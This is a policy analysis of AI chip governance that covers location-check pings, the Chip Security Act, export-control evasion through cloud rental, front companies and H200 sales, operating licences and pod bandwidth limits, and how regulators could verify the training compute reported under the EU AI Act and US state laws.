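If pings had a fixed cost of $50 million and a running cost of $5 per chip, covering a million chips would cost $55 per chip. If inspections cost $500 per chip and caught every diverted chip, pings would still be better value as long as they caught more than 11 per cent of diverted chips. These numbers are illustrative and not CSET's, but they show that pings can be more cost-effective than inspections and still miss most smuggling.

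The simulations are strong evidence that pings are the cheaper way to generate leads, at least within the range of costs and detection rates that CSET considered, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling would stop. Feldgoise says that the added costs could deter some smugglers but that the size of the effect is "unknowable". The study concludes that a ping system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and serious limitations that the debate has neglected. Investigators would also need to follow up the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

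CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose a method, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise, a reseller could pass on a chip along with the duty to report it, and the duty might get lost.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks a condition of export. It covers the chips and computers in two US export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions, which have the following deadlines:

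- Within one year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the product, as far as is practicable with the techniques feasible when the Act passes.
- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule on reporting. Companies would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. The rule must allow them reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.
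- Within two years, the department must complete an assessment of stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years in which it may require those it considers appropriate.

In the 2025 version, the first two deadlines were 180 days and the assessment was due after one year. That version also obliged the department to require suitable stronger mechanisms ("shall"), while the new one only permits it to ("may"). If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not begin until the end of 2030.

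The bill allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the approved site, so it doesn't require pings. Rehman rightly points out that if owners know when the auditors are coming, they can bring chips back for the day or move incriminating equipment out, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The department could presumably demand this in its rules, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

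Companies would carry out the checks and keep the evidence. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, stresses that companies prove where their chips are and that the government doesn't track them. The bill lets the Commerce Department keep its own record of the location and end user of every exported chip, but doesn't require it to. Without a shared record, BIS would have trouble noticing that the same chip had appeared in two companies' reports.

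The reporting duty suits a ping-based check because a failed check can't prove diversion and the committee's text doesn't require proof. But the duty could produce a great many reports. If 1 per cent of a million exported chips were broken, switched off or offline at any time, companies would have 10,000 chips to account for. BIS would need a way to separate suspicious clusters from routine failures.

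The bill also has a clause, quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, stating that the Act does not require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a product, such as kill switches and geofencing. Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. Under the Act, a smuggled chip that failed every check could therefore keep working, and the hardware would not need the tamper resistance of an enforceable operating licence.

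Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In November, senators were considering three chip-security bills for inclusion, one of which was the Chip Security Act. Negotiations were still under way on 18 November, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

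### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to think the tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

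Nvidia has since announced that it will require location verification from some foreign cloud companies, using its Fleet Intelligence software, but it has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The plan makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general. It doesn't show that they would withstand a smuggler who extracts keys, so the association can fairly call them "untested" in that respect.

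Nvidia has also objected that the bill would put backdoors, kill switches and spyware into its products. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", which overstates the clause, at least as the group quotes it. The clause only rules out reading the Act as a requirement for kill switches. A company could still add one, and another law could still require it. The reply does rebut the narrower claim that this bill would force Nvidia to build a kill switch. As for spyware, a ping needs only a signature and a time, and reveals nothing about the customer's model or data. It does reveal roughly where the customer's chips are and whether they are switched on, which some customers will want to keep private.

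Foreign buyers may not find these distinctions reassuring. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve America's lead in AI. CSIS also asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology. Neither estimates lost sales. The risk probably depends on how good the alternatives are. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, which suggests buyers still had strong reasons to prefer American ones. That advantage could shrink as Chinese chips improve.

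The Tech Policy Press essay *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage and a risk* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. This argument is stronger against continuous tracking than against pings, because a landmark needs only an internet connection and a trustworthy operator, and an occasional check is enough to expose a missing shipment. Chips on isolated networks can't answer pings, but the bill allows them to be audited instead.

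The essay's other argument, which is more troublesome for the bill's supporters, is that a ping would give the same result whether a GPU in Singapore was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were already remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check because nobody has moved them.

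## When does export control need more than a location check?

An owner can break export rules without moving a chip. A forbidden customer can rent it over the internet, a front company can hold it for somebody else, or a buyer with a valid export licence can use it for a banned purpose. In all three cases, a location check would correctly show that the chip is where it should be.

### Rented chips

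*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import advanced chips. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, objected to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

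The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. A data centre that served them before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

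*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of 140,000 by Nvidia's 8-bit figure, so 86 of them, little more than one rack, would exceed the threshold.

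At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. A customer who rented almost that many in each of ten unconnected data centres could do it in less than six weeks, if the training could be split between them. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, but those of ten separate providers might not qualify. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a job could run across ten clusters, monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to compare payments, identities and access times across many small accounts, most of which belong to researchers and ordinary businesses.

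Evidence that a provider is renting chips to a forbidden customer is mostly in the provider's own records. Ansari notes that providers already record chip-hours, chip types and the connections between chips, for billing and fraud detection. A chip can't identify who is paying for it, but it could help check that these records are complete. If signed records from the chips in a data centre showed a million hours of work and the invoices covered only 800,000, BIS would know to ask about the other 200,000. A dishonest provider could still bill the missing hours to an invented customer, so somebody has to check the customers as well.

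BIS may also need to know what the tenant is running, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic would not show whether the exemption applies, since companies train recommender systems too. Workload attestation might show this, once it exists in a form that a dishonest operator can't defeat.

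The rule applies to exports, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to cloud services. Tang and Tran read the bill as an attempt to give BIS a clearer basis for restricting such rentals.

### Front companies

A shell company costs very little compared with the chips it can buy. Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers can set one up online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. In many countries, an exemption in the January 2025 export rules would have let a single company import 1,700 H100s a year, worth $42.5 million, without an export licence. BIS never enforced those rules and has rescinded most of them.

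Exporters can verify a chip's identity from the chip itself, but to find out who owns it, they have to look at company filings, shareholders and directors. In the IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends that exporters use specialised software to search such records for links to restricted organisations, including those on BIS's Entity List. Avellar chose methods that could be in place in about a year.

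Avellar regards these checks as a good way to screen a buyer before a sale, but not to monitor it afterwards. A company could change owners within days of passing. Repeating the search would catch only the ownership changes that appear in public records.

It also matters who does the checking. An exporter knows its customers but wants to make the sale, while BIS has no stake in the sale but is short of staff and modern technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would not fully fix those shortages. The report suggests accredited private auditors as a third option, but no accreditation system exists yet.

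### H200s sold to China

The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell one to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for direct exports from the United States to China and Macau. Among other things, the applicant must certify that:

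- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to American customers for use at home
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test chips from every shipment before export.

The applicant must also list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China or seven other places. The laboratory test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than described in the application. After the chips arrive, BIS depends on the buyer's procedures and on whatever it can learn from outside.

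Tang and Tran doubt that this will be enough. Buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can conceal the real user, and China's policy of joining civilian and military development makes it hard to tell commercial purposes from military ones. Nvidia's existing location software also doesn't cover chips of the H200's generation.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as China's factories were expected to make in 2026. But Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testified in late April that the Commerce Secretary had just told the Senate that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips.

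A record of a chip's computations would rarely expose a banned use, because the same program, doing much the same arithmetic, can train a model to recognise either faulty car parts or enemy vehicles. Avellar suggests comparing the buyer's declared use with its known line of business. This comparison would raise doubts about an insurance company that ordered thousands of chips for weather forecasting, but not about a large technology company with both civilian and military customers.

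### Chips that need a licence to run

A location check can reveal a violation, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Although BIS can threaten to cut off future supplies to a data centre in Singapore, it has little leverage over a buyer who has already smuggled chips into China. An operating licence, which is separate from the export licence that permits the sale, would let a regulator disable the chip itself.

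*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a form of "offline licensing" simple enough to deliver as a firmware update. The chip doesn't have to be connected to the regulator, so the owner can request a licence by email and copy it onto an isolated machine.

Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then works through these steps:

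1. After secure boot, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number.
3. If the licence fails any of these checks, the chip refuses to compute and asks for another.
4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
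5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The check on the chip's identity stops an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the check on the licence number stops the owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The meter can't distinguish a permitted use from a banned one.

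Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Recording which licences the chip has used is difficult, because an owner who could restore an old copy of the record could reuse them all. Petrie suggests keeping the record in tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never repair, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one of 100 fuses, weekly licences would use them up in less than two years. Monthly licences would take about eight years, but a smuggled chip could then work for up to a month after the regulator stopped renewing its licence.

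If the chip has no suitable memory, it can instead create a request containing a random number each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign it. This prevents reuse but makes every restart depend on a reply. In the basic design, switching off a chip also erases the rest of its current allowance.

Petrie's chip does no work without a licence. In a design from RAND, an American research organisation, a chip whose licence has expired instead drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. According to Ansari, RAND noted the similarity to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. A chip running at 1 per cent could probably still test itself and load a new licence. A hundred thousand expired chips would take up as much space as the same number of licensed ones, but have the raw speed of only a thousand.

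### Ways around a licence

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop and could reach chips within a year. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but they don't show how much protected memory is free. Ansari's 2026 survey still rates operating licences as needing research and development.

A firmware update can add licensing to chips already sold, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making installing the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Neither condition would persuade a smuggler, so the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China would keep running on their old firmware. New chips could leave the factory with licensing installed and older firmware permanently blocked.

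A licence is also easy to forward. A front company in Malaysia could apply for licences in its own name and email them to the people running its chips in Shenzhen, so the regulator would have to tie each renewal to something else, such as a recent location check or an inspection. The combination would be much stronger than either part alone, because a smuggled chip that failed its location check would soon stop working instead of just raising suspicion.

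Under this scheme, anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences for every chip, though requiring signatures from several regulators would reduce the risk. Owners might also tamper with the meter's wiring. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree, but then a faulty meter could stop an innocent owner's chip.

Lawful owners would want spare licences in case the renewal service failed. In a large training run the chips wait for one another, so a few expired licences could hold up thousands of machines. But spares also let a banned owner keep working. If each chip holds four spare licences that each last a week, a data centre can survive a month-long outage, and a banned owner can continue for at least a month. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more.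 This limits the stockpile but can't remove the conflict between protecting lawful owners from outages and cutting off banned ones quickly.

### Chips with fixed partners

A less drastic option is a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer or regulator authorises a group of chips, often called a pod, to exchange data at full speed, while their links to chips outside the group stay slow. The owner can run models on the pod, or train small ones, but can't easily join many pods into a cluster for training a leading model. A smuggler who broke up a pod to sell the chips separately would also have less to offer, because the chips would lose their fast links to one another.

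Ansari reports a proposal to limit bandwidth outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second. The idea originated in a request for comments from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, each GPU's connection to the network outside the rack is hundreds of times faster than that limit. Nobody has built chips with such a restriction.

The pod has to be small enough that a very large computation would take too long to be practical. Eight H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about a century to perform 10^25 FLOP, but a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would need less than three years at 16-bit precision. A regulator that defined a pod by its number of chips would have to lower that number with each new generation of chips.

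The limit works best against the usual way of training on many pods, in which each pod holds a copy of the model, trains on different data and exchanges its changes with the others after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), those changes total about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them over a single link of 1 gigabyte per second would take 20 seconds. If each step needed five seconds of computation, the chips would be idle four-fifths of the time.

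Low-communication training avoids most of that delay because each pod runs many steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same pods would compute for about 42 minutes and then communicate for 20 seconds, so the delay from the link limit would take up less than 1 per cent of their time.

Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A one-gigabit internet connection carries an eighth as much data as the proposed limit would allow, so the limit would hardly have slowed them.

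These runs aren't evidence that anyone could train a leading model under the limit. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the EU threshold. When pods work alone for long periods, their copies of the model also diverge, which can make the combined model worse or require more computation. Each pod also needs enough memory to hold its copy. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold about 40 billion parameters. A Rubin rack, with 288 gigabytes per GPU, could hold more than a trillion.

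Memory may therefore be a stronger barrier than bandwidth, at least for small pods of older chips. Ansari found no quantitative study of a bandwidth limit that would block frontier training while leaving legitimate supercomputing alone. He also quotes Ramiah and colleagues, who call the long-term usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable" even though their own plan relies on chip controls. A regulator would be unwise to base an export policy on fixed sets without a quantitative study of the bandwidth limit, because the training methods could improve faster than the chips in use can be replaced.

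### When restriction is worth the trouble

Neither design does much about a forbidden tenant until someone discovers the tenancy.

| Violation | What an operating licence adds | What a fixed set adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | The chip stops, if renewal depends on a location check | Chips separated from their pod lose their fast links |
| Remote rental | The regulator can threaten to cut off the provider | Nothing, if the provider has permission to run a large cluster |
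| Front company | The chips stop after the regulator discovers the real owner | The owner has trouble combining pods, even if nobody discovers the deception |
| Banned use | The chips stop after the regulator learns of the use | Large-scale training becomes harder; running models does not |

Cutting off a cloud provider would punish its lawful customers, and the provider can close the offending account itself. For rented chips, better records and customer checks therefore look more useful than restrictions in the hardware. Operating licences are most useful when the chip is beyond the reach of the law, but that is also where its owner has the most time and freedom to break the licensing mechanism.

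Buyers also have reasons to object. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable for one government to be able to disable their chips. An attack on the licensing service could also disable the chips once the spare licences ran out. Fixed sets of chips don't need regular licence renewals, but the owner would need permission to replace a broken chip with one from outside the pod.

China may be the least willing customer. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has tied some approvals of foreign chips to purchases of Chinese ones, and they warn that each added American condition strengthens China's case for domestic alternatives. Petrie hopes that licensing would appeal to manufacturers by opening markets that export controls now close, possibly including China. Burga opposes using licensing to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat any such mechanism.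 The H200 policy complicates his objection, since chips sold under it need no operating licence. Requiring even a breakable licence would be an improvement if the sales were going ahead anyway, but not if the licence became the reason for selling more or better chips.

Burga would use the features as an incentive in countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. He proposed letting a company in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand import up to 200 H100s a year without an export licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. CNAS (2024) likewise recommended exempting chips with approved features from new restrictions. Under Burga's draft rule, a manufacturer could qualify with location checks, a way of slowing the chip down, or both, as long as the features were hard to bypass. Manufacturers would probably start with location checks, which need less new engineering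 and are easier to sell to customers who worry about being cut off.

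## What does a domestic regulator need to know about a training run?

A domestic regulator usually knows who the leading developers are and can question their staff, so it has less need to know where a chip is than an export-control agency does. It mainly needs to know how much computation went into training each model, because that total determines which rules apply.

### Current laws

The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, have a model recalled and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now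 inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that a model kept in-house may not be exempt.

Three American states set their training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so they cover practically every major developer in the world.

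| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
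| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours; safety framework and annual independent audit | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a licence to train a model. The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest. Under it, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state from 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file. This creates a register of developers, but no official has to decide whether a training run is safe enough to start.

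The federal government has not gone as far. Its June 2026 order sets up a voluntary framework and, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, "does not constitute a mandatory licensing or pre-clearance regime". Whether the order covers a model depends on the model's score on a classified test of cyber capabilities, not on its training compute.

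The number of models above the thresholds is growing quickly. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's lower threshold and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff.

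*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator using them this way could accept a fairly rough estimate of each run's compute, as long as it didn't miss any large runs.

### Calculating the total

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give a formula based on hardware:

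*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds and *H* each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. *U* is utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the Commission uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the H100. The total is

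20,000 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is six times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the American threshold of 10^26. The run would pass the EU threshold on its fifteenth day and would need almost five months to reach the American one.

A second formula gives *C* as about 6*PD* for a model with *P* parameters trained on *D* tokens (fragments of text). Each parameter takes about two operations per token in the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would also need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

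Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both a hardware-based and a model-based calculation and comparing them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible difference. A tenfold cutoff would be too lenient for the run above, because an accurate model-based figure and a false hardware-based figure just under the EU threshold would differ by only a factor of six. A gap of more than a factor of two or three should be enough for the regulator to ask for the underlying records.

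### When a developer knows

The EU requires providers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. The law firm Freshfields notes that this notice can be due before training is complete.

Erben and colleagues describe how the estimate improves as a project advances. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how many parameters the model will have and how much compute is available. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before the start make the estimate more reliable. The developer commits chips to the run at most two weeks before it starts. Erben and colleagues recommend treating this as the moment of knowledge because the estimate is good enough by then. The developer could then give the regulator the cluster's specifications, the expected utilisation, a timetable, and the shortest and longest likely duration.

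On that reading, the developer would have to give notice of the 90-day run before the run passed the EU threshold. But some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and no run has a clear beginning. In that case, Erben and colleagues would require notice once a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set time.

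### What a company could misstate

Each term in the hardware formula leaves different evidence.

| Term | How a company could understate it | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Leave out a cluster or a rented block of chips | Purchase records, cloud bills, electricity use |
| Time | Leave out an early stage or later fine-tuning | Cloud bills, job logs, staff |
| Peak speed | Use the figure for a slower chip or number format | Inventories, attested chip identities, training code |
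| Utilisation | Claim that the chips were idle more often | The model-based estimate, performance logs, attested operation counters |

Even an honest developer can easily get peak speed wrong. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, but an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and a Rubin GPU more than four times as many. A developer who trained on a Rubin cluster in 8-bit format but entered the 16-bit speed, with the same utilisation, would report less than a quarter of the true total.

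Utilisation is the hardest term for an outsider to check, because the evidence is mostly in the developer's own logs. But to bring the 90-day run below the EU threshold by understating utilisation alone, the developer would have to claim 6.5 per cent, and few people would believe that a company had left $600 million worth of chips almost idle for three months.

Smaller lies are more plausible. If a developer ran at 40 per cent utilisation but claimed 33 per cent, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would appear to be at about the American threshold. The law treats models just above and just below the threshold differently, but their risks are probably similar. The misstatements that are hardest to catch are therefore also the least harmful, unless many developers make them.

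### Records outside the developer's control

Cloud providers' billing records are the best starting point, since a company other than the developer keeps them for its own reasons. A provider can estimate how much computation a customer used by multiplying the number of chips rented by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound on the computation used to train any one model, because the customer may have spent some of the time on experiments or on running finished models. A regulator can therefore use the estimate to show that a customer stayed below a threshold, but would need other evidence to show that a single model exceeded it.

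The records are less independent if the developer and the cloud provider are closely linked or belong to the same company. They may also be hard for the EU to obtain, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its provider for records to support its own report.

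Electricity records provide another check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could use 14 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the operator reported only 5,000 chips, it would have to explain what was using the other 10.5 megawatts. But Ansari notes that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

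Workload classifiers try to make that distinction by combining power use with other signals, such as network traffic and activity in a chip's processing cores and memory. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. These tests did not involve users trying to disguise their work, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers under those conditions. Accuracy also falls when a run is spread across several providers.

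A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate can still produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would find 95 of the training jobs, but would also flag 495 jobs that were not training. Screening by size first would help a lot, because very few customers use thousands of chips for weeks. The regulator could then ask those customers what they were doing.

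Some of the best evidence would come from employees, such as the engineers who know how many chips a large run used and the accountants who know what it cost. EU whistleblower protection applies to breaches of the AI Act, and Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating training compute from a model's test results, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. The method needs no confidential data. Because better algorithms can produce the same results with less compute, an unexpectedly good score doesn't prove that a report was false, though it is a reason to ask questions.

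### Counting operations on the chip

An operation counter would replace estimates of speed and utilisation with a measurement. For near-term domestic regulation, Ansari favours adapting the H100's existing counters if providers cooperate, but he considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator. A separate guarantee processor could avoid counting the same work twice, but no published study has measured how much it would slow the chip. The small security blocks proposed as off-switches could also count operations, each deducting from an allowance as the chip works, but they would have no protective enclosure.

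A perfect counter would still give the wrong number for the EU's purposes, because not all of a chip's computation counts under the law. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of auxiliary models. It also excludes recomputation, in which chips save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A counter would then show about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that legally counts as 6 × 10^25.

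To correct the total, the regulator would need to know which operations belonged to which model and what they were for. That information is in the developer's job logs and code, so a counter can't replace examining those records.

### Can the law do without special hardware?

Ordinary legal powers look sufficient to enforce the current reporting duties. The leading developers want to sell their models and have little to gain from understating the models' size. A company that lied would need false internal records that matched its cloud bills, its electricity use and what its employees might say under questioning.

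The strongest reason for doubt is that comparing records doesn't reliably expose a well-coordinated fraud. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator who relies on a developer's disclosures can only check those disclosures against each other, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. But a domestic regulator who suspects fraud can seek that access by legal means, without having prepared every chip in advance.

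Weak penalties are a more immediate problem, at least in the United States. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent to the same amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. At that rate, a run at the American threshold costs about $70 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is about 1.4 per cent of the training cost. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. Raising the American penalties would be much simpler than redesigning chips.

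The Illinois Senate's text lets independent auditors see everything reasonably necessary to check whether a developer has complied with its safety and transparency duties. It doesn't specifically require them to recalculate the training compute, but a state worried about false totals could add that task, and auditors could do it with existing records.

Hardware evidence could still save time and protect secrets. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would report the size of a workload without exposing the developer's intellectual property. A regulator could offer fewer inspections to developers who supplied such reports. This arrangement would become more attractive if hundreds of models passed the thresholds, since a small staff can't examine them all by hand. For now, hardware reporting makes more sense as an option for developers than as a legal requirement.

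### Clusters the developer owns

A company with its own data centre has no cloud provider to keep independent records. The regulator can still obtain records from the chip seller and the electricity supplier, but it first has to know that the cluster exists.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The 20,000-chip cluster in the example would have been far below that threshold, even though it could pass the EU's training threshold in 15 days. To cover every cluster able to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a register would have to start at about 3,200 H100s, or roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

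Erben and colleagues suggest that chip sellers also report large sales. The regulator could then compare sales with registrations to look for buyers who had never registered a cluster, and inspectors could count the chips in registered clusters. An operation counter would add little until these checks were done, because a company that hides a cluster will not report its counter readings either.

### Runs split among providers

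Splitting a run among providers can keep any one of them from seeing enough to raise an alarm, even though the run's legal total stays the same. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. The 90-day run uses about 43 million, so dividing it equally among seven providers would keep each share below the threshold.

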